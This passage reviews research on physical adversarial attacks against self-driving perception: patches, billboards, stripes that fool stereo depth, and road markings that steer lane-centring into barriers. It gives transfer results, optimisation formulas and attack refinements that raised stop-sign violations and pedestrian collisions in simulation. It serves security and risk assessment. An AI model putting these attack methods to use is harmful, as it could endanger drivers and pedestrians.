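They first pasted patches near the centre of the Cityscapes photographs. They optimised one version for a single fixed position and another with expectation over transformation, which varied its position and size and added noise. As a control they used a patch with a random pattern, because any patch hides part of the scene. The largest patches covered nearly 9% of the frame. With the random pattern, the network DDRNet scored 0.65. The patch optimised over transformations lowered this to 0.45, and the fixed-position patch lowered it to 0.09. The score of a fourth network, PSPNet, fell from 0.67 to 0.01 or less with either optimised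 patch. They left PSPNet out of the later tests because they wanted real-time models.

The second setting was CARLA, a driving simulator, where they put the patches on virtual billboards measuring 3.75 by 7.5 metres. They added a third version of the patch, optimised for one billboard using the exact positions of the billboard and the camera. The table shows how far each network's score fell compared with a random pattern. The Cityscapes figures are for the smallest patch they tested, about 2% of the frame, and the CARLA figures are averages over three street scenes.

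| Network | Cityscapes, fixed position | Cityscapes, varied views | CARLA, fixed position | CARLA, varied views | CARLA, made for the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| BiSeNet | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| DDRNet | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The sizes of the losses in the two settings are not directly comparable, because Nesti and colleagues retrained the networks for CARLA and the CARLA scores include the pixels that the billboard covers. But the ranking of the patches by strength also changed, which the scoring can hardly explain. The fixed-position patch was the strongest on photographs but had almost no effect on the simulated billboard, so tests on photographs alone would not have shown which attack works best there.

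Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, extended the tests to pairs of patches. On Cityscapes, splitting the largest patch into two with the same total area lowered ICNet's score from 0.43 to 0.21. In CARLA, they used two full-sized billboards, twice the area of the single-patch test, and described a large improvement in the attack. However, the loss relative to random patterns, averaged over all networks and scenes, rose only from about 0.06 to 0.07.

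The researchers also tried to make pedestrians disappear from the model's output, which would be more dangerous than scattered errors. A pair of patches tuned to one particular photograph reduced DDRNet's score for pedestrians from 0.65 to 0.26. When one pair had to work on every photograph, the score fell only from 0.89 to 0.88. The second result is more relevant to a roadside patch, which has to work on many frames. Some other changes were much easier to cause. One pair of patches that worked across photographs made DDRNet label most of the road as pavement.

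For the third setting, Rossolini and colleagues drove through their city with a dashboard camera, optimised a patch on 1,000 of the images and printed it as a poster of 1 by 2 metres. Unlike a random poster, it changed a significant area of ICNet's output, but the output stayed correct in parts of the image far from the poster. To measure the effect, they covered the poster with white pixels in each frame and compared ICNet's outputs for the original and covered frames. When the car was some distance away, the output changed for fewer than 15% of the pixels outside the poster, and the effect grew as the car came closer.

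The street test produced no accuracy score because nobody had labelled the true class of every pixel. It used one poster against one network, and the poster had about a fourteenth of the area of the simulated billboards, so its small size may partly explain its weak effect. The researchers say they did so little outdoor testing because they needed a low-traffic street corner that the network normally labels well, a large rigid print is expensive, and the weather changes during the day.

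Both in CARLA and on real streets, most errors stayed close to the patch. Rossolini attributes the differences between networks largely to their design. In early experiments, a component of BiSeNet that averages features over the whole image seemed to let a patch affect distant regions. Nesti and colleagues conclude that the weak results outside the digital tests cast doubt on whether such attacks matter in practice. That conclusion is fair for attacks meant to corrupt a whole scene, but less so for a poster beside a pedestrian crossing, where a local error could be enough. A score averaged over all classes and pixels does not distinguish between these cases.

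### What a patch loses between the file and the camera

A printer cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show. Designers therefore often add a penalty for colours outside the printer's range, which is zero for a pixel that exactly matches a printable colour. Printing also loses fine detail, and the camera then adds noise and blur. Optimised patterns suffer from this more than ordinary pictures do, because neighbouring pixels in them often have unrelated colours. A second penalty discourages such jumps. For a patch p with pixels p(i, j), it is

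S = Σ [ (p(i+1, j) − p(i, j))² + (p(i, j+1) − p(i, j))² ]

A smooth pattern has a small S and survives blurring better. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) notes that such a pattern may also be harder to detect with defences that search for unusually busy areas of an image, but it does not test any of these defences.

Distance has a more drastic effect, because it determines how many pixels the patch gets. In a simple camera model, an object of width W at distance Z appears

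w = f · W / Z

pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, a sign one metre wide spans 100 pixels at 10 metres and only 25 at 40 metres. Any detail finer than one of those 25 pixels blends into its surroundings. Seen from 60 degrees to the side, the sign is also only about half as wide. Sunlight, shadow and the camera's own image processing then change the colours again.

A designer can prepare for these losses by simulating them, but Rossolini warns that simulating more transformations probably weakens the patch in each situation.

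Researchers can also record the losses instead of simulating them. Eykholt and colleagues did this in 2018 in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, the study that made stickers on stop signs the standard example of a physical attack. According to *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, their method captured physical variation directly, whereas earlier work had relied on digital transformations. The stickers were visible but meant to pass for graffiti. The white-box attack targeted a sign classifier, and follow-up work that year extended it to detectors.

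### Making the tests repeatable

Two outdoor tests of the same patch never have the same light, traffic and camera position, so a difference in results may not be caused by the patch. *CARLA-GEAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that removes this problem in simulation. The user chooses a billboard or the back of a truck, and the tool places the car, other vehicles and pedestrians at random positions around that surface and saves the camera images with the correct labels.

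The random positions come from a seed, a number that makes the random choices repeatable. With the same seed, the tool can produce three otherwise identical sets of images, one with an optimised patch, one with a random pattern and one with no patch, so any difference in the model's output must come from the patch. The published sets cover nine billboard situations and one truck, and the tool supports segmentation, depth estimation and two forms of object detection. Generating a test set of 50 images takes about eight minutes.

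They used the tool to test the attacks under clear and cloudy skies at noon and sunset, and in light rain. None of these conditions affected the attacks much. They left out heavy rain, fog and night because the networks had not been trained on such images, so the result does not apply to the conditions in which cameras perform worst.

CARLA's images look different from real photographs, and nobody knows how well results carry over to real roads. The usual accuracy scores can also miss an attack. In object detection, the measured effect was consistently small even where the researchers could see that the patch was disturbing the output. A small drop in the score in CARLA is therefore weak evidence that a patch is harmless.

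Physical tests can also be made more repeatable. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* describes a set-up that uses cardboard cut-outs in place of people and shows patches on screens, which control the patches' size, position and angle. The test still uses a real camera, but a screen emits its own light, so it cannot reproduce the effects of ink and paper.

### An attempt to reproduce a traffic-sign attack

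In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked, as a security analyst would, how hard it would be for a competent outsider to use a published attack. They chose GRAPHITE, a method for designing patches for traffic signs, because they considered it the most advanced one with adequate documentation and code. They used its white-box version against a classifier of German road signs.

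The researchers came close to reproducing the digital result. The GRAPHITE paper left out several settings and the published code had faults that needed fixing, so they wrote their own version. Their patches fooled the classifier in 75% of simulated viewing conditions, compared with the published 78%. The share dropped to 55% when they tested the patches under a different set of simulated conditions from the one used in the design. They suspect that the patches were partly fitted to the particular conditions that GRAPHITE simulates.

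They then tested which changes reduced the attack's success rate most. Darkening the image lowered it from a baseline of 70% to 54%, and brightening the image lowered it to 35%. A change of perspective alone lowered it to 23%. When they combined a perspective change with brighter, more saturated images and small errors in the patch's rotation and colour, only 7% of attempts succeeded.

The physical test took place in a laboratory, using patches printed on ordinary office paper and stuck to a real stop sign as accurately as possible. Successes were not counted systematically. The attack worked fairly well under different lighting, but distance and angle had a strong effect, and a small adjustment of the camera was enough to turn a success into a failure. A patch this fragile indoors, with the camera and sign both stationary, would probably do worse when filmed from a moving car.

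Hamon and Junklewitz report that, despite their expertise in AI and security, they could not find a reliable way to produce robust printed patches in the limited time they had. They think this should lower the threat rating for such attacks. In the worked example of a five-factor rating, the white-box patch would drop from medium feasibility to very low if an analyst took their experience to mean that the design takes longer than a month.

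Such a reduction in the patch's rating calls for caution for two reasons. First, most of the work went into dealing with faulty code and missing documentation, which an attacker with a finished pattern would avoid. The attacker would still have to print and place the pattern accurately, which also caused trouble in the laboratory. Second, a sign can be attacked without a patch. The two researchers mention the argument that modifying a sign at random might have similar effects. If so, the sign would be just as exposed even if the patch were rated lower.

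Their study covers one attack on one classifier, so it cannot settle how feasible patches are in general. It does show that a high published success rate is a poor guide to how much effort it takes to achieve that rate elsewhere. Feasibility ratings have lacked this kind of evidence.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies measure the gap between digital and physical success more precisely, but they do not establish that it has narrowed. The most informative is by Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*. They photograph a real scene from many positions, build a three-dimensional reconstruction from the photographs, and attach a patch to a surface in it. They can then compute what a camera would see from any position. If θ stands for one viewing condition, including the distance, angle and camera settings, and S(θ) is 1 when the attack succeeds, the result is the set

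E = { θ : S(θ) = 1 }

which they call the patch's operational envelope. It replaces a single success rate with a map of where the patch works.

They checked the method against photographs of real patches in seven scenes. Its success rates agreed with the physical ones to 99.3%, compared with 93.5% for the usual method of transforming a flat patch and pasting it into an image. Despite this high average, the older method failed badly at short distances and steep angles, where it could predict high success although the physical patch almost never worked. A pasted patch stays legible at side angles that reduce a real one to a thin, distorted strip. A car is at such an angle to a roadside sign just before passing it.

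Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to many more scenes, including 28 from the driving dataset of Waymo, a robotaxi company. Patches that worked from the view they were designed for often failed outside a narrow range of other views. Simulating the geometry of the scene more accurately could widen that range. The penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt changes mainly affected how the patch looked and printed. Hamon and Junklewitz also found that viewpoint mattered most.

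Other recent measurements come from aerial images, where the camera looks down on vehicles, so they are only indirect evidence about driving. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patches on a car's roof with strips laid around the car. The strips were the most effective in digital tests, where they reduced the detector's confidence that an object was present by up to 86%. As in CARLA, the digital ranking did not hold. The roof patch worked better once printed because the camera could see it more consistently. Simulating weather while designing the patches did not reliably help.

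The physical test in the aerial study of printable decals was too small to show whether the patches succeed less often in print than in simulation. The patches succeeded in 12.1% of simulated views, but the physical test, which used decals on two model vehicles, established only that the real rate was no higher than 13.3%. The real rate could therefore be much lower than the simulated rate or equal to it. Two independent studies had found that physical success was lower, which makes a real gap more plausible.

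*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports results more favourable to the attacker, with consistently high success rates after printing, both in front of a camera and in real scenes. This suggests that some newer designs still work well after printing. It does not establish a trend, because the recent studies differ from the earlier ones in their tasks, models, patch sizes and definitions of success. To measure a trend, researchers would have to print old and new patches at the same size, film them from the same positions and test them on the same models.

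## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

Hamon and Junklewitz struggled to print a reliable patch even though they had full access to the classifier. Someone attacking a production car would normally lack that access, because carmakers keep their models confidential. In some experiments, a patch becomes useless against a model the attacker doesn't know, while in others it works nearly as well as it does against a known one.

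### Substitutes for full knowledge

One substitute for the target model is a set of stand-ins, public models that do the same job, on which the attacker designs a patch meant to transfer. Using several stand-ins makes it harder for the patch to rely on the quirks of one. The attacker then looks for

p* = argmin over p of [ α₁·L₁(p) + α₂·L₂(p) + … + α_K·L_K(p) ]

where L₁(p) is the first stand-in's average confidence in the correct answer when patch p is in view, and the weights α set how much each of the K stand-ins counts.

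Another substitute is to query the target itself. A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient, which is the direction of change in the patch that raises the model's confidence fastest, and then change the patch the opposite way. A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by testing pairs of slightly different patches:

g ≈ u · [ L(p + σu) − L(p − σu) ] / 2σ

Here u is a random pattern of changes, σ is a small step, and L is the confidence score that the target outputs. If adding the changes lowers L, the attacker keeps changing the patch in that direction. Averaging over many random patterns improves the estimate, but each pattern requires two queries. A patch 200 pixels square has 120,000 colour values, so testing each value separately would take at least 120,000 queries for a single update.

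An attacker cannot refine a patch by repeatedly querying the detector in a passing car. At 30 miles per hour, the car covers the last 40 metres before a sign in about three seconds and films some 60 frames. The attacker would have to change the patch between frames and read the detector's output, which stays inside the car. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, add that large numbers of queries are costly and easily raise alarms. Queries become realistic only if the attacker has a copy of the system to test, and the finished patch must then transfer from the copy to the victim's car.

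The last substitute is to exploit a weakness shared by every system of a type, such as one in how two cameras measure distance. This may not require a model. If the target is a moving car whose outputs the attacker cannot read, the realistic options are stand-in models and shared weaknesses.

### Segmentation patches that do not transfer

*Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) directly compares white-box and transferred patches. The researchers optimised one patch for each of seven segmentation networks and tested every patch on all seven. They pasted each patch, which covered about 2% of the frame, into the centre of Cityscapes street photographs that they had not used to design it. The table shows the mean intersection over union, where a lower score means a stronger attack.

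| Network | Random pattern | Patch built on this network | Strongest patch built on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S | 0.865 | 0.779 | 0.863 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.862 | 0.732 | 0.861 |
| PIDNet-L | 0.900 | 0.791 | 0.898 |
| ICNet | 0.656 | 0.620 | 0.654 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.711 | 0.651 | 0.712 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.684 | 0.299 | 0.684 |
| SegFormer | 0.812 | 0.449 | 0.810 |

Across 42 pairings of a patch with a network it was not made for, no patch lowered the score by more than 0.0023 compared with a random pattern. Patches did not transfer even between the three PIDNet models, which are small, medium and large versions of the same design.

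Secrecy therefore removes almost all of the patch's effect if the attacker works with one stand-in network and takes no special steps. But Shekhar and colleagues did not try to make their patches transferable, and they name patches that work on several networks at once as their next goal. Their result does not rule out such patches.

### Detector patches that do transfer

Patches against object detectors behave very differently. Cao and colleagues, some of whom work at the carmaker Changan, assumed the attacker had one stand-in detector and a set of low-resolution photographs of people. They used each of eight detectors to build a patch, then tested every patch on all eight.

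Cao and colleagues also used a stricter definition of success. Most studies report mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. A patch can lower this score by splitting one good box around a pedestrian into several poor ones. In their examples, mAP fell to nearly zero even though the detector had not completely missed anyone, and a car would presumably still brake for a badly drawn box. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if at least one person in the image had no box touching them.

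By this measure, patches succeeded in an average of 57% of images against the detector they were built on and 52% against the other seven. For one detector, YOLOv4, white-box knowledge even seemed to make the attack less effective. The patch built on YOLOv4 succeeded against it in 26% of images, while the seven patches built on other detectors succeeded in 31% to 44%. The design method probably explains part of this. It disturbs the detector the patch is built on during optimisation so that the patch does not depend on that detector's details. This helps the patch work against other detectors but may weaken it against the original one.

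The April 2026 study *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* uses several stand-ins and adjusts their weights during the optimisation. It tests combinations of three detectors, so readers can compare the results for each detector when the attacker knows it and when the attacker does not. The figures are mAP in percent on a collection of everyday photographs, and lower is again better for the attacker.

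| Detector | Plain grey square | Patches whose stand-ins included this detector | Patch built on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 58.9 | 22.9 to 33.1 | 28.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.0 | 28.3 to 29.4 | 33.9 |
| SSD | 56.9 | 21.0 to 30.7 | 32.1 |

The attacker still achieved roughly 70% to 85% of the largest reduction without access to the target. These are mAP figures, so they probably overstate how often an object disappeared completely. The study shows pictures of its printed-patch tests but gives no success rates for them, so the comparison holds only for digital images. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also reports transfer in both directions between the YOLO family and Faster R-CNN, which has a different architecture.

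Placement may partly explain why detector patches transfer when segmentation patches do not. Both detector studies put a patch on every object to be hidden, while a segmentation patch in the middle of the frame has to change the labels of pixels it does not cover. Placement also limits the threat, because an attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian this way must get the pattern onto the pedestrian. A poster beside the road would not work.

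Similar architecture does not reliably predict whether a patch will transfer either. In *Beyond Crash*, a patch built on one end-to-end driving model kept a 100% success rate, by one of the study's measures, on two versions of another. The models used the same type of network to process images but differed in other parts. This test represents a car whose software has changed since the attacker obtained a copy, and it suggests that an update may not disable a patch. The PIDNet results suggest the opposite, so a manufacturer would have to test its own models.

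### One patch against several perception models

A car runs several models at once, and an attacker may know only some of them. *ATTA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether one patch could mislead an obstacle detector, a traffic-sign recogniser and a lane detector. It designed the patch to draw attention in the models' attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence a model's decision, rather than optimising it against each model's final output. The reasoning was that all three models must select the important parts of a scene, whatever they do with them afterwards.

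The table shows how often a patch caused errors in scenes it was not designed for. The errors counted were missed objects, detections of objects that weren't there, and misidentified objects.

| Model tested | Patch built on this model | Patches built on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection | 60.5% | 63.8% and 67.0% |
| Traffic signs | 97.8% | 7.5% and 8.6% |
| Lane detection | 78.2% | 5.9% and 6.9% |

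The obstacle detector appears to be equally vulnerable to all three patches, but transfer may explain little of this. Two older attack methods, which barely affected the sign model, also caused errors in 36% to 70% of the obstacle images. Without a random pattern for comparison, it is unclear how many of these errors any foreign object would have caused. For signs and lanes, attacks lost nearly all their effect when the attacker did not know the model.

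Even when the attacker had full knowledge, a patch designed for all three models fooled the sign model in 26% of images, compared with 91% for a patch designed for the sign model alone. The researchers then added patches to 76 of their own road photographs, each showing an obstacle, a sign and lane markings. All three models failed in the same way in 21% of the photographs, and in 7.5% when the patch came from a different scene. These models date from before 2025, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest. The experiment still shows that a patch can fool each model separately far more often than it fools all of them together.

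### Searching for patterns that confuse stereo cameras

A stereo camera measures distance with two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted sideways, a distance in pixels called the disparity. The depth is

z = f · b / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, b is the distance between the lenses and d is the disparity. Suppose f is 1,000 and the lenses are half a metre apart. A car 20 metres ahead then has a disparity of 25 pixels. If the software matches the wrong points and gets 20 pixels, the car appears to be 25 metres away. If it gets 30, the car appears to be 16.7 metres away. The same mistake of five pixels therefore produces a larger error when it moves the object farther away than when it moves it closer.

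*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on nine stereo models at different levels of attacker knowledge. Each attack's score was the share of pixels on the patch given a clearly wrong disparity. Patches optimised pixel by pixel with white-box knowledge mostly scored high on the model they were built for. But even the most transferable version scored below 0.1 in 85% of the 72 pairings with a different model, and three other versions did worse. Adding more stand-in models did not help.

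An automated search then replaced pixel optimisation. It combined simple visual properties, such as colour and texture, into whole patterns and kept the combinations that worked. When the search could query the target, the resulting patterns scored between 0.62 and 0.90, which matched or exceeded the best white-box patches. When the attacker could use only a stand-in model, none of the pairings scored below 0.1 and 60% scored above 0.5. Using more stand-ins now helped in many cases. For example, patterns found on one model scored 0.33 against a model called Mocha, while patterns found on three scored 0.70.

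Knowing all of one model's weights thus helped the attacker less than using a pattern that exploits an assumption all the models make, such as that neighbouring points usually have similar depths. The search took 800 rounds of trial and error, which is feasible on a copy of the car's system but not on a passing car. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker could obtain a copy, citing a hacker who extracted the depth data from a Tesla in 2021.

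### Stripes that need no machine learning

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) went further and used no adversarial machine learning. It showed that plain repeating patterns, such as stripes, can control the distance that a stereo camera measures to a real obstacle. Such a pattern is not an adversarial patch in the strict sense, because nobody optimises it against a model.

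Stereo matching depends on finding the one point in the second image that corresponds to a point in the first. On a striped surface, every stripe looks like its neighbours. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, express the problem as

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s) for every whole number n

C is the cost of matching pixel x at disparity d, and s is the spacing of the pattern in pixels. The cost is low when the two points look alike. If the correct match has a low cost, so do the matches one, two or three stripes away. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness they found to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, both of which influence the match the software chooses.

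They tested the patterns on two conventional matching algorithms, three deep-learning models, a system that combines stereo images with laser measurements, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving scenario in which the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the following vehicle's perception system then judged part of it to be closer than it was. In a driving test with real equipment, half a second of exposure was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. In the CARLA simulator, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h, at which a car covers about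 5.6 metres in half a second.

A patch that hides a stop sign has to work in frame after frame, but a brief error can be enough when an obstacle suddenly seems close, because the car has to react immediately. Making an obstacle seem farther away could be more dangerous, since the car might brake too late, but the reported result on the road is unnecessary braking, not a collision.

Xing and colleagues found that a striped surface does not always fool a stereo system. When they repeated a pattern inside a patch, the system measured 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7 metres. Repetition creates several plausible matches, but the software may still choose the right one. To cause a particular error, an attacker probably has to suit the pattern to the camera and the distance, which requires some knowledge of the camera, though perhaps not of the model.

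The weakness nevertheless appears in products from different makers and in both conventional and learned software, so keeping a neural network's weights secret would not remove it. *Illusion of Depth* also reports that existing defences were ineffective. The team proposes using the similarity scores from the matching process to detect and suppress suspicious depths. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, notes that fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker, which makes it an ordinary safety problem as well.

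*DoubleStar* (2021) had already shown that strong lights could make stereo software match two different bright spots as one object and detect an obstacle that did not exist. Both attacks are limited to systems that rely on stereo depth, so a car that uses single cameras or radar to measure distance would need a separate test. The tested version also needs a projector, which makes it harder to deploy than a printed sheet.

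### What an attacker can find out about a real car

Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) argue in *Crash Course* that secrecy protects cars. They reviewed published attacks and identified four common requirements: access to the model's parameters, access to its outputs, direct control of its input, and the ability to place something physical on the road. They consider the first three unrealistic or demanding for most attackers. They think a real attacker has little access to the architecture or training data, cannot easily tamper with sensors, and must cope with changing weather and traffic. They conclude that closed architectures mitigate several threats at every level of automation, but acknowledge that this is security by obscurity.

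Chi, Msahli and colleagues survey 51 attacks in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*. They start from the same premise of confidentiality but reach a less reassuring conclusion. Even if the weights are secret, an attacker can use an open-source model with the same function, and can look up the sensors once they know the make of car. They may also be able to buy the same sensor or the whole vehicle.

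Marchiori and colleagues play down transfer because simple image manipulations, made without gradients, often outperform patches built on stand-in models. If so, this also counts against their conclusion, because attackers have a simpler method that needs even less knowledge, such as the stripes.

Marchiori and colleagues also ask whether an automated car would handle an attacker with these limits better than a human driver would. They compare how easy each is to attack, how fast each responds, how quickly each recovers and how well each adapts. At Levels 1 and 2, they judge that human drivers adapt better. Higher automation gives attackers more to target, but they expect it to recover and adapt better, and at Level 5 it may outperform people in a broader range of situations. Their assessment of Level 3 relies on the driver taking over once the attack is detected.

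This assessment rests on reasoning rather than tests with drivers, and the paper recommends a practical test bed to check it. The braking result casts doubt on the Level 3 argument in particular, because half a second leaves a driver hardly any time to notice the attack and take control. It is also unknown how often people would misjudge the distance to the same striped surface, so nobody can say how much better or worse a human driver would do.

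### Does secrecy lower severity or feasibility?

Keeping a model secret does not make an attack less severe. A car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the people behind it equally whether the attacker used stolen weights or a set of stripes. Marchiori and colleagues suggest that an attacker with limited knowledge will find it harder to cause a specific error than to disrupt the system generally. That could prevent a particular attacker from causing some of the worst outcomes, but it belongs in the feasibility rating, not the severity rating.

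Keeping a model secret can lower attack feasibility, by an amount that depends on the task. Secrecy almost completely blocked the segmentation patches, hindered the pedestrian patches only slightly, and offers little protection against patterns that exploit stereo matching itself. A manufacturer that claims risk-rating points for keeping its model confidential should therefore test it against simple patterns made without any model, as well as patches transferred from other models.

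## Driving tests in simulation and on test vehicles

A model's wrong output can cause harm only if it affects the vehicle's steering or brakes. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) searched for papers on attacks that manipulate a vehicle's surroundings to cause a system-level failure. Their search returned 9,748 papers, which they cut to 1,125 by venue and finally to 21. The drop partly reflects strict selection and doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, but it suggests that few researchers had studied how an attack changes the vehicle's behaviour.

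*AD²* (2026) divides tests of driving systems into open-loop and closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the system receives recorded sensor data, and researchers compare the path it plans with the path an expert drove. In a closed-loop test, the system drives, so its actions change what the camera films next. *CriticalScenes* (2026) warns that a path that looks reasonable against a recording may turn out differently when the system must replan repeatedly.

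A test in a simulator is not necessarily closed-loop. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, for example, put patches on trucks in the CARLA simulator, but ran only a detector on images sampled from several viewpoints.

### How a car can stop for a sign it mostly misses

Suppose a patch makes a detector miss a stop sign in 70% of frames, and the camera takes 20 frames per second. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability of 20 misses in a row is

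0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008

or about 1 in 1,250. In one second of driving, the detector will almost certainly find the sign at least once.

Whether one detection is enough depends on the tracker. Wang and colleagues describe two tracker settings: how many consecutive detections the tracker needs before accepting an object, and how many consecutive misses it allows before dropping the object. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, uses four detections and six misses. For the same 20 frames, these settings give the following probabilities.

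| Event within 20 frames | Probability |
|---|---|
| The detector misses the sign in every frame | 0.08% |
| Four detections in a row, so the tracker accepts the sign | About 10% |
| Six misses in a row, so the tracker drops a sign it had already accepted | About 54% |

The tiny first number is therefore less reassuring than it looks. If the miss rate stayed at 70%, this tracker would usually fail to accept the sign within a second. A tracker with a longer memory helps only if it has already accepted the sign. One research tracker keeps an object until the detector has missed it 40 times in a row, which takes two seconds.

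When the car still stops despite the patch, it is usually because the miss rate falls as the car approaches the sign. The sign fills more of the image and the angle changes, so a pattern that worked at 40 metres may fail at 20. The car needs only an accepted detection before the last point at which it can still stop, not continuous detection all the way to the junction.

Real misses are not independent, however, and this makes the danger greater. Two frames taken a twentieth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, with the same patch, light and viewing angle. If the patch fools the detector in the first frame, it will probably fool it in the next. Suppose the overall miss rate is still 70%, but each miss is followed by another with a probability of 95%. The probability of 20 misses in a row is then

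0.7 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.26

which is more than 300 times higher than before. Two patches with the same average miss rate can therefore pose very different dangers.

Some attacks don't need a long run of errors. The stripes that confuse stereo cameras, for example, triggered emergency braking after half a second.

### Stop-sign attacks designed around the car

Wang and colleagues tested published stop-sign attacks in simulation. The attacks caused high miss rates but never made the car run the stop line, because the tracker had always accepted the sign before the car reached its braking point.

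Their method may have made the car look safer than it was. In the simulator, they deleted detections at random at the miss rate for each distance band, which treats misses within a band as independent. On a real road, misses might come in longer runs and cause some violations.

They then redesigned the attacks. First, they matched the sign sizes in the design to what a moving car's camera records. A car at constant speed spends most of its approach far from the sign, so most frames show a small sign. Second, they focused on the distances between the farthest point at which the detector can find a normal sign and the last point at which the car can still stop. The table shows how often the car crossed the line without stopping in ten runs. It never did so with an unaltered sign in these settings.

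| Detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Either change alone raised the violation rate by 20 to 28 percentage points on average, and both together raised it by about 70. The average miss rate changed much less. For YOLOv5, it rose from 41% to 62%, while violations at 35 miles per hour went from none of the ten runs to all ten.

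Higher speed helps the attacker because a faster car must start braking farther from the sign, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. At 25 miles per hour, the car could wait to brake until it was 10 to 15 metres away, and at that distance the first redesigned patch for YOLOv5 hid the sign in only 4% of frames. The patch caused no violations at that speed, and Wang and colleagues had to adjust the pattern further to get one in ten runs.

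Braking strength matters for the same reason. A further test at 35 miles per hour used three tracker settings and two braking rates. The original attack on YOLOv5 never succeeded when the car braked at 6 metres per second squared, but it caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs when the car braked at 3.4. The gentler braking increases the stopping distance, calculated as v²/2a, from about 20 metres to 36. A sticker that is harmless to one car can therefore be dangerous to another that has the same detector but brakes more gently.

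Wang and colleagues also tested a pattern printed on a pedestrian's shirt. With the original attack, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned version raised this to 82%. The finding that older attacks fail against whole vehicles therefore applies to stop signs but not to every object, and hitting a pedestrian at 25 to 35 miles per hour is the more severe outcome. However, they list no results without a patch for the pedestrian and braking tests, so some of these failures may have had other causes.

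### A road patch and the driver's reaction time

An older study, *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), had already designed a patch to account for a vehicle's movement. It attacked automated lane centring, a Level 2 feature that steers the car while the driver watches the road. The target was OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people install in ordinary cars. The patch lay on the road and looked like dirt on a repaired surface.

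Fooling such a system in a single frame has almost no effect. The software limited steering changes to a quarter of a degree every hundredth of a second, so at 45 miles per hour one bad frame could move the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The patch has to work in many consecutive frames, and what the camera sees in each one depends on how far the car has already turned. Sato and colleagues therefore simulated the car's motion while they optimised the pattern.

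The researchers compared the motion-based method, which follows the car's path, with ordinary expectation over transformation, which varies the view at random. They used 80 scenarios from recorded drives and altered the images to match the car's new position, which approximates a closed-loop test. With a 12-metre patch, the ordinary method never pushed the car out of its lane, while the motion-based method did so in 66% of scenarios. With a 36-metre patch, the ordinary method succeeded in 50% of scenarios and the motion-based method in 100%.

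In the paper's main test, the attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of scenarios and took no more than 0.903 seconds on average. The paper uses 2.5 seconds as the average driver's reaction time to a road hazard. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 18 metres in 0.903 seconds and 50 metres in 2.5 seconds, so even an attentive driver would probably react too late. In a hazard analysis, this would justify a poor controllability rating for a Level 2 car, even though a driver is present.

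Sato and colleagues then tested the steps between the patch and a crash separately:

- **From the printed patch to the steering command.** They printed a road and a patch at one twelfth of full size and filmed them with OpenPilot's own camera. The system chose a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the intended 23.4. The effect held under 12 lighting conditions.
- **From the patch to a collision in simulation.** In a closed-loop simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions in each of two scenarios. The simulated patch was 5.4 metres wide and 70 metres long.
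- **From false lane data to a collision on a real road.** They drove a 2019 Toyota Camry at about 28 miles per hour and fed false lane positions into the software. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten runs, and in none of ten runs without the attack.

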